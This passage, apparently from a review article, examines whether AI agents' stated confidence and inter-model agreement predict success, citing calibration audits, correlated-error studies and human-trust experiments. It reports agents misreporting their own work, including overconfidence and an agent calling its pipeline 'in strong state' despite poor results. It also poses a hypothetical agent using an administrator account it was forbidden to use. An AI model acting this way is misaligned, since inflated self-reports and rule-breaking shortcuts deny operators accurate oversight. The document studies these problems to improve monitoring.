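Suppose z\* is zero. In 70% of simulated runs, the truck spends four steps on the road and then reaches the goal, for a total of 600. In the other 30%, the gang catches it after four steps, for a total of −1,400. Weighted by probability, the gains and losses both come to 420, so the score is 0. The truck succeeds in most runs, but a capture loses more points than a delivery gains. A supervisor could easily misread the score as an even chance of success. Another version of the formula counts only how many runs fall on each side of z\*, regardless of the size of the gains and losses. It gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which a supervisor who knew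 the formula could convert back to 70%.

Israelsen and colleagues also acknowledge that a moderately positive score can mean either frequent small gains with a slight risk of disaster or a rare large gain with frequent small losses. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the robot is at fault. In 10,000 simulated runs of one typical problem, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the score was negative. The truck was using the best possible plan, but the roads and starting positions made the task hard.

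Solver quality addresses the plan itself. The best plan usually takes too long to compute, so the truck uses an approximate planner that simulates moves to a limited depth. The method compares this planner with a slower, trusted one:

1. Engineers run the trusted planner on many sample road networks and record the totals it achieves.
2. They train a model to predict the mean and spread of the trusted planner's totals on a new network.
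3. The truck simulates its own planner on the network it is about to enter and compares the result with the prediction.

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, H, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals, and T and C stand for the trusted planner and the truck's own, then for bell-shaped distributions:

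H² = 1 − √[2σ_Tσ_C / (σ_T² + σ_C²)] × exp[−(μ_T − μ_C)² / 4(σ_T² + σ_C²)]

M = ±H√f, with f = |μ_T − μ_C| / (range of totals seen in training)

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

M is positive if the truck's own planner has the higher mean. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two planners are equally good. (The paper's printed formulas reverse the sign and divide M by 5, but that would contradict its own description of how the score behaves.)

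If the trusted planner averages 600 and the truck's planner averages 400, each with a standard deviation of 200, and the training totals span 2,000 points, then H is 0.34, f is 0.1 and the score is 0.74. If the training totals spanned only 200 points, the same gap would matter much more, and the score would drop to 0.31.

In simulations on a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as a trusted planner that looked 9 ahead. But on a network of 45 intersections, a planner that looked 10 moves ahead did much worse than a trusted one that looked 25 ahead. A figure that engineers had measured on the small network would therefore have been wrong for the same planner on the large one.

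The two factors also need to be interpreted together. In another simulation, the truck's planner stopped before its calculation had converged, and outcome assessment fell to −1. A supervisor who saw only that score might have blamed the roads, when the problem was the unfinished plan. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend showing at least these two factors together. They suggest that a single summary could use the lowest of the five scores, but describe the summary as largely notional so far.

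The truck can also repeat the assessment during the trip, for example when recent events were very unlikely under its model, or after the trip, using the outcome. A forecast made before the trip depends entirely on the truck's model, so if the model is wrong, the truck can be confident in a wrong forecast. Israelsen and colleagues recommend checking the forecasts against real results, for instance with the Brier score. Researchers have separately tested whether supervisors make better decisions when they see these scores.

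### Confidence from language-model agents

The easiest confidence figure to get from an agent built on a language model is stated confidence, the probability of success that the model gives when asked. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested this with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. With every action, the agent had to give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Before any special training, these estimates were almost useless for telling successful attempts from failed ones. Their AUROC, a measure of discrimination on which 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, was between 0.46 and 0.58 in the three settings.

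Developers with access to the model's internal outputs can estimate confidence from token probabilities instead. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the model is less certain how to continue. In all three of Hathidara's settings, this measure predicted the untrained agent's success better than its stated confidence did. But a model can be uncertain about its wording or its next action without being uncertain about the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and that an agent may be uncertain which of two actions to take because both would work.

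The last action alone may also be a poor guide to a long run. The method in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore uses the token probabilities from every step. It treats the whole record as evidence about the outcome, so it can take account of trouble early in a run that ends with a fluent, confident message. A separate estimator of this kind needs past runs with known outcomes to learn from, and it may need new ones if the agent or its tasks change. (Agreement among repeated runs is a further possible source of a figure, with problems of its own.)

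Developers can also train the agent's stated confidence directly on known outcomes. Hathidara based the reward for each confidence estimate on its Brier score, so the agent earned the highest average reward by stating the true probability. On recorded runs, the AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85. On live household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The improvement is real but easy to overstate, because a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent in two of the three settings. Its AUROCs were 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed the influence of those two variables, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.81, so it contained some additional information. The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would probably fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad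 one at the same task. Its confidence could therefore help an operator decide which tasks to give it, but not whether to interrupt one that is already running.

Training also made the token-based measure unreliable. The agent became much more certain of its word choices, including on steps from failed attempts. In two of the settings, the measure's AUROC fell to 0.40 and 0.43, so an operator who still relied on it would have done worse than by guessing.

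### From one step to the whole task

Whatever its source, a confidence figure may refer to a single step or to the whole task, and the two can differ widely. If the payments agent's repair takes ten steps, all of which must work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the repair succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An operator who sees only the ten figures of 95% might not realize that the repair has a 40% chance of failing. If each of T required steps independently fails with probability λ, the task succeeds with probability (1 − λ)^T. At 95% per step, the chance of success is about 36% for 20 steps and 8% for 50. To have a 95% chance of completing ten steps, the agent would need about 99.5% on each.

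Multiplying the figures is only correct if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step works half the time, so a confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. If both steps work on heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one works on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. With ρ for the correlation between the two outcomes, the exact formula is:

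P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance of finishing could be anywhere between 50%, if no two steps ever fail in the same run, and 95%, if they always fail together. The step figures alone cannot narrow this range. Multiplying gives the correct chance if each figure is the probability that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. This calculation still assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can retry a failed command or change their plan.

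In practice, failures seem to cluster. Lin and colleagues found positive dependence between steps in household tasks with two models, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the reliability of runs longer than a few steps. This means 60% may be too pessimistic for a real ten-step repair, although it is still a much better warning than 95%.

Asking the agent at each step how likely it is to complete the whole task avoids the multiplication, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues tested four models in three experiments with up to 50 steps, and stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They found that pooling all the steps could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. They recommend reporting calibration separately for different points in the task, because a system with good average calibration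 may be least reliable just before it finishes.

### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. For estimates made before the attempt, the second agent could read the code but not change or run it. For estimates made afterwards, it reviewed the proposed solution. In a variant of this review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

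In the table, overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Tasks solved | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Overconfidence after bug hunt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
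| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident both before and after the attempt. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so an operator who accepted any attempt rated above 90% would have accepted nearly all of them, and most failed. Across the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, but only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

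Seeing the finished work did not help the models separate good solutions from bad ones. In one case, the estimator gave a browser change a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent-looking solution distracts the model from what makes the task hard. The AUROC was lower after the attempt than before it for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

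The bug hunt reduced overconfidence but did not always give the operator more information. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points whether the solution was right or wrong. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated GPT's ordinary estimates much better with a statistical correction, which lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of correction does not change the ranking of cases, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Like the agent that always states its overall success rate, the corrected model would be well calibrated but of little help in choosing which solutions to check. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered the estimates more for wrong solutions than for right ones, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

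Estimates made partway through the work were no more dependable. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was about as large in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so it would have been a poor warning for an operator. Only Gemini became noticeably better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones as it went on.

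*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports the opposite drift in Claude's confidence. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models up to 70 tool calls for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and asked for a confidence estimate after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The two audits used different Claude models and different tasks, and in this one the working agent itself gave the estimates. The direction of the drift seems to depend on details like these, so an operator needs past results from the same set-up to interpret a rising or falling figure.

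In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve about half of the tasks. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell comparatively little. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and made almost no profit. Once the researchers allowed for caution about losses, the models' choices were roughly consistent with their own estimates, and their main weakness was that those estimates were too high.

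Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling which tasks they could do, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. In the more recent tests in *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and predicted their chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on the easier of two sets of tasks and by 15 on the harder set. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 points on the easier set and 41 on the harder one. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

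*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside agent work. Models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The audit results may therefore not apply to routine work, because Kaddour and colleagues chose tasks that the models usually failed. The same models might be much less overconfident, or even underconfident, about a repair that nearly always works, so subtracting a fixed 40 points from every figure would be a poor correction.

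In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), three ways of asking agents for confidence all produced inflated figures. According to the paper, the figures are still useful for ranking cases, but not as probabilities unless someone first recalibrates them against results. The AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.64 in the table suggest that even the ranking is weak on hard programming tasks. An operator who reviewed the lowest-rated solutions first would do only slightly better than one who reviewed solutions in random order.

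Optimistic remarks in an agent's running commentary can mislead in the same way. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent working on a machine-learning problem wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was supposed to improve. The agent tended to make such remarks after changing code or launching a job, before it had any results. An operator can learn more by checking whether the agent has run a test.

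### Success at the task and staying within instructions

All of these audits scored the agents on whether they completed the task, which in the programming tests meant whether the code worked. By this standard, an agent could be right to report 95% confidence and still be very likely to do something the operator had forbidden.

The confidence figures for robots can also cover behavior, but only if an evaluator includes it in the outcome assessment, for example by requiring the truck to stay at least four intersections away from the gang. Otherwise, a trip that reaches the goal counts as a success even if the truck gets closer than that. The alignment factor is the closest thing to a check on whether the robot has understood its instructions, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can establish whether a robot's model represents all of a user's goals.

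Designers of monitoring software have reason to separate task failures from guardrail violations. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) does this in its scheme for detecting problems in agent systems. It lists incomplete tasks and wrong outputs as one kind of issue. It lists guardrail violations separately, along with security and compliance problems such as breaking access rules, exposing sensitive data and causing unintended side effects.

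If a confidence estimate covers only whether payments will be restored, a run counts as a success even when the payments agent restores them by using an administrator account it was told not to use. The chance that the agent will break a rule would need a separate estimate, and checking that estimate would require records of which past runs broke the rules as well as which ones fixed the fault.

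## Audits of whether agreement between AI models signals correctness

The payments operator's screen also shows, next to the 82%, that four of five agents agree. An agreement score relies on the agents making different mistakes, so that several of them rarely reach the same wrong answer. It does not rely on an agent's ability to judge its own work, which is often weak. Researchers have tested how far this holds for AI models and found that when several models all gave the same answer, they were almost always right on some tests but wrong about 30% of the time on another.

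### The jury theorem

The argument for counting votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. Suppose every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time.

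The same assumptions determine how much a particular split is worth. Let p be each agent's accuracy, with a agents on the larger side and b on the smaller. If neither answer was more likely at the outset, then:

odds that the larger side is right = [p / (1 − p)]^(a − b)

If the theorem's conditions held and each agent were right 80% of the time (p = 80%), a four-to-one split would give odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, that the majority is right, and a unanimous vote of five would give 99.9%. "4 of 5 agents agree" would then be much stronger evidence than 80% confidence.

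Both conditions can fail. Five independent agents that are each right only 40% of the time produce a correct majority 32% of the time, and adding more agents like them makes a correct majority less likely. Independence is harder to achieve than accuracy above one half. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which proves a version of the theorem for AI models, calls independence an idealization because models that learn from overlapping data share biases. Preventing the models from communicating does not remove those biases. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), language models that produced trading signals without communicating still agreed.

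### False agreement between two systems

False agreement occurs when two or more systems accept the same false claim. For two systems, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. It uses each system's error rate, p₁ and p₂, which here means the share of false claims that the system accepts, and the correlation r between their errors:

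FA = p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose one system accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds about two percentage points, which is 0.3 times the product of their standard deviations (0.065).

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better system's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing |
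|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum here) | 5% | None |

Two systems cannot agree on a false claim more often than the more accurate one errs, so the correlation between their errors cannot exceed 0.69 for this pair. At a correlation of 0.3, which is ordinary for AI models, about five times as many false claims get past both systems as would if their errors were independent. An operator who investigates only disagreements would then miss about half of the more accurate system's mistakes.

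### The effective number of votes

For larger panels, a common summary is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent voters would carry as much information as the panel. If each of k votes has variance v and every pair has correlation r, the average vote has variance v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k. An average of n independent votes has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

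*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces this use of the formula to Boland's (1989) and Ladha's (1992) work on voting. The result never exceeds 1/r, no matter how many voters join.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)).

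The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%, even after Kohli allowed for some questions being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

The nine models were unanimous on 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. Unanimous answers from nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. If a review costs 10 and catches every error, an operator with 99.99% accurate answers would save money on average by skipping reviews unless a mistake cost more than 100,000. At 90.9% accuracy, that limit falls to about 110. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any model disagreed.

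Some of this apparent shared error may come from ambiguous sentences that the models read the same way as each other but differently from most of the human annotators. But even on questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

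The effective number of votes describes a panel only roughly. For example, three models might each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, with every pair sharing five errors. If all three share the same five errors, the majority is wrong only on those five questions, each time unanimously. If each pair shares a different five, the majority is wrong on 15 questions, but never unanimously. In both cases the correlation is 0.06 and the effective number of votes is 2.7.

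Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model in a panel fails. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems are too few to measure the gap precisely, but no vote among those models could have been right on more than 94.8% of the set. Measuring how often a panel is unanimous and wrong therefore requires counting those cases directly.

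### Repeated runs of one model

A designer with only one model can run it several times and report how often the answers match. The answers can vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Ding (2026) audited this kind of agreement in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models released in 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano). In a graduate course, 53 students collected 50 answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

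More agreement went with more correct answers for every model and on both tests, but the relationship was weak. High agreement was most misleading for GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA questions, and the majority answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those, so an operator who trusted GPT-4.1 more because its answers were more consistent would have been worse off.

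Part of the agreement came from the position of the answer options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its preferred answer stayed the same in all orders for only 35% of the questions. Both models tested this way avoided option D, whatever it contained. If an agent chooses from a fixed menu of repairs, its designer could shuffle the menu between runs so that a habit of picking the first item is not mistaken for agreement.

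These models are old, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small check on three newer Claude models, with ten answers per question. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, gave the most consistent answers but was less accurate than the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of a model's answers to a question matched, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why more runs add so little. When models in its tests estimated unknown quantities, a model's estimates for a question scattered independently around an average that was itself wrong. Averaging more runs cancels the scatter but doesn't remove the bias. On three of four data sets, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for two different models. Even at a correlation of 0.68, a lower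 figure from another audit, the effective number of votes would stay below 1.5 after any number of runs.

Agreement between runs can still save money. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the answers had settled, and it used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. The rule needs agreement to predict only what further runs would produce, which is easier than predicting whether the answer is right.

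### Different models with the same wrong answers

Agreement between models from different companies is weaker evidence of correctness than their separate origins might suggest, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This overlap was greater between models from the same company. It was also greater between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Improving every model in a panel may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share that all the models make.

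Almost all the models that miss a question can choose the same attractive wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure would be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed. A few questions were also unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models did not receive.

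The majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a correct answer was outvoted on about 14% of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average accuracy was about 75%, so someone picking a model blindly would usually have done better with the vote.

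Mixing model families is a common precaution, and Gorbett and colleagues tested it. They had 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, judge the same claims in pairs. They read each model's verdict from its text output and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

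The false-agreement formula explains these small gains. With error rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. If the replacement system has an error rate of 8% instead of 5%, false agreement returns to 2.9%. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

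In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose a panel of models without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program compressed two models' responses together. Responses that share patterns compress better together, which suggests that the models produce text in similar ways. Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the association was modest. Five-model panels chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels.

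### What contradictions can certify without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and nobody knows this in live operation. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. For the payments agents, a pair could be "A backup was running at 14:05" and "No backup was running at 14:05". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two agents each accept both claims, they share an error, which is clear even without knowing whether a backup was running.

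The share of pairs on which both systems accept both the true claim and the false one is a guaranteed minimum for the false-agreement rate. Suppose two systems judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, but also both accept the true claim in six of those ten. Counting the six contradictions shows that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, although the true rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, both systems accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

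Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled verdicts cannot certify a higher minimum rate of shared error than contradictions do. The only maximum they can certify is the rate at which both systems accept the same claim, which is too high to be useful. On three of their data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that the typical pair of models both accepted in their text outputs were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. Contradictions certified a minimum of between 2% and 11%.

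A low count of shared contradictions therefore doesn't show that agreement is reliable, particularly for systems trained to be consistent. These systems rarely contradict themselves, so the test misses nearly all their shared errors. The guarantee also fails if a supposed pair of opposites contains two true claims or two false ones. The test is most useful for ruling out a bad panel before deployment. For example, if two agents often share contradictions about backups, their agreement about backups is weak evidence that they are correct.

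Confidence can help find some of the errors that remain when models agree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. Among the lowest-ranked 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of the agreed claims overall. A unanimous answer may therefore be worth checking when one agent has low confidence, although this result came from probes, not from confidence that the models stated.

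### When agreement is good evidence

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the strongest case for agreement as a sign of correctness. Four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered every problem once, without seeing the others' work. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they were unanimous on 85% and right on 99.5% of those. The method did much worse on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

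| Test | Answer format | Majority right | Unanimous answers right | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Open | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | Four options | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Liu explains the difference by what happens when models are wrong. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the same tempting answer that misleads the others. For a panel of M models:

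share unanimous and wrong = P(all M wrong) × s^M

Suppose four models all fail on the same 10% of questions. If s is 0.9, they all give the same wrong answer on 6.6% of all questions. If s is 0.3, they do so on only 0.08%, and they disagree on nearly all the questions they jointly fail. s tends to be low in mathematics because a slip in a long calculation can produce many different wrong numbers. In the GPQA cases that Liu inspected, every model had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

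The number of possible answers explains much of the conflict between the studies. Kohli's models chose from three labels and Manrique and colleagues' from four options, so models that were wrong were more likely to agree on the same answer. Accuracy also matters. Liu's panel was usually right on MATH-500 but usually wrong on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where the jury theorem would give no reason to trust a majority even if errors were independent. These models might do better on GPQA and MMLU-Pro in another set-up, and their unanimous answers might then be more reliable.

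Models can all fail on the same question even when they write their own answers. When Chen gave a panel of models the GPQA questions without the multiple-choice options, every model failed on 12.7% of them. This was a higher share than with the options, because a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. However, an operator is more likely to notice the failure in the open format, because the wrong answers are less likely to match.

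The format also matters for agents that act. "Restart the database" is one of a few obvious repairs, so four agents could easily choose it for bad reasons. If four agents separately trace the fault to the same line of a configuration file, their agreement is much less likely to be a coincidence, though they could all have followed the same misleading log entry. Liu's test with computer programs is consistent with this. It counted two programs as agreeing if they produced identical outputs on the same inputs. Programs passed separate tests 95.2% of the time when they all agreed and 52.9% of the time when they split.

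Liu also found that different models were a better use of money than repeated runs of one model. On 30 difficult competition problems, the majority answer was right 70% of the time for four different models and 43.3% of the time for 32 runs of a single model. Some of the four models may have been stronger than the single model, but distinct models still did 12.5 to 16.7 points better when Liu matched the number of answers and the accuracy of the members. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for runs of one model, 0.52 for models of one family and 0.47 for models from different families.

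Disagreement from a second model can also expose mistakes that the first model makes with confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to calculate how improbable the words in the first model's answer were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this signal had a mean AUROC of 0.73 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On grade-school arithmetic problems, checking whether the two models gave the same answer had an AUROC of 0.90.

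In most of these comparisons, the second model was more accurate, so an operator could often have used its answer and ignored the first model's. On MMLU, however, models of similar size from different families were also good checkers. The signal failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 0.85. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

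The studies also test agreement in different ways. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues mostly compare a panel's vote with its best member, and the vote often does worse. Liu and Gorbett and Jana mostly test whether agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. A panel can fail the first test and pass the second, as Kohli's did. Its vote added almost nothing to accuracy, but its unanimous answers were right far more often than its split ones. The second test matters more for an operator deciding what to review.

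### What an honest agreement score would show

A vote count alone doesn't show the operator how far the agents' errors overlap. The effective number of votes would correct the impression that five agents give five independent opinions. But it describes the panel's overall record and is the same for every recommendation, so it can't help the operator choose between cases. It is more useful to the designer who picks the agents. The operator needs information about the particular split of votes, as in this invented example for the payments screen.

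| Shown beside "4 of 5 agents agree" | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim they agree on | Restarting the main database will restore payments |
| The record of similar splits | Right in 168 of 200 four-to-one splits on database faults |
| The best agent's record on the same cases | Agent 2 alone was right in 170 |
| What the agreeing agents share | Three run on the same model, and all four read one monitoring feed |
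| The dissenting agent's reason | Agent 5 found that a backup is running |

The record turns the count into a probability that somebody has checked. Here it is 84%, well short of the 98% that independence would imply for agents that are each right 80% of the time. The best agent's record shows whether the vote adds anything. The shared model and feed warn the operator about errors that may not appear in the record, such as a feed that has never failed before. The audits give little guidance on this last risk, because they mostly gave models fixed questions and did not test agents that gather their own evidence or read each other's messages. The dissenting agent's reason may matter more than the other four votes. (How people respond when they see agreement or dissent is a separate question.)

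A record like this takes time to build. With 168 successes in 200 cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Measuring rare errors takes more cases. If a panel has been unanimous 60 times and never wrong, its true error rate when unanimous could still be as high as 5%, and it would take about 300 unanimous cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1%. The count should start again when a designer replaces one of the models or changes what the agents can see. Until there are enough cases, the screen should show the vote, the shared sources and the reason for any dissent, without a percentage.

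## Experiments in which people see one system's confidence

An accurate confidence figure helps only if the operator uses it well, which controlled experiments can test. In most of these experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees an AI system's answer with or without a confidence figure, and then gives a final answer. Researchers count how often participants switch to the AI's answer and how often their final answers are right. People generally follow an AI more when it displays high confidence, but results are much less consistent on whether they then make better decisions.

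### Better-placed trust without better decisions

The standard early result comes from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). In the experiment, 72 crowd workers judged whether a person in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, spread evenly over AI confidence levels from 50% to 100%. Workers earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten it would be right about similar people.

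Workers who saw no confidence score relied on the AI about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw one relied on the AI much more when the score was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration. Showing the score did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the two together were no more accurate than the AI alone, even when its confidence was low.

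Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases marked 90% and on 60 of 100 cases marked 60%, while a worker alone would get 75 and 55 right. Following the AI every time gives 150 right answers. A worker who follows it at 90% but relies on their own judgment at 60% is using the score as its designers hoped, but gets only 145. If the worker could get 70 of the harder cases right, the same behavior would give 160.

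This holds however much the two sets of errors overlap. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let a and h be the accuracy of the AI and the person at a given confidence level, and let b be the share of cases that both get right. Then:

share where only the AI is right − share where only the person is right = (a − b) − (h − b) = a − h

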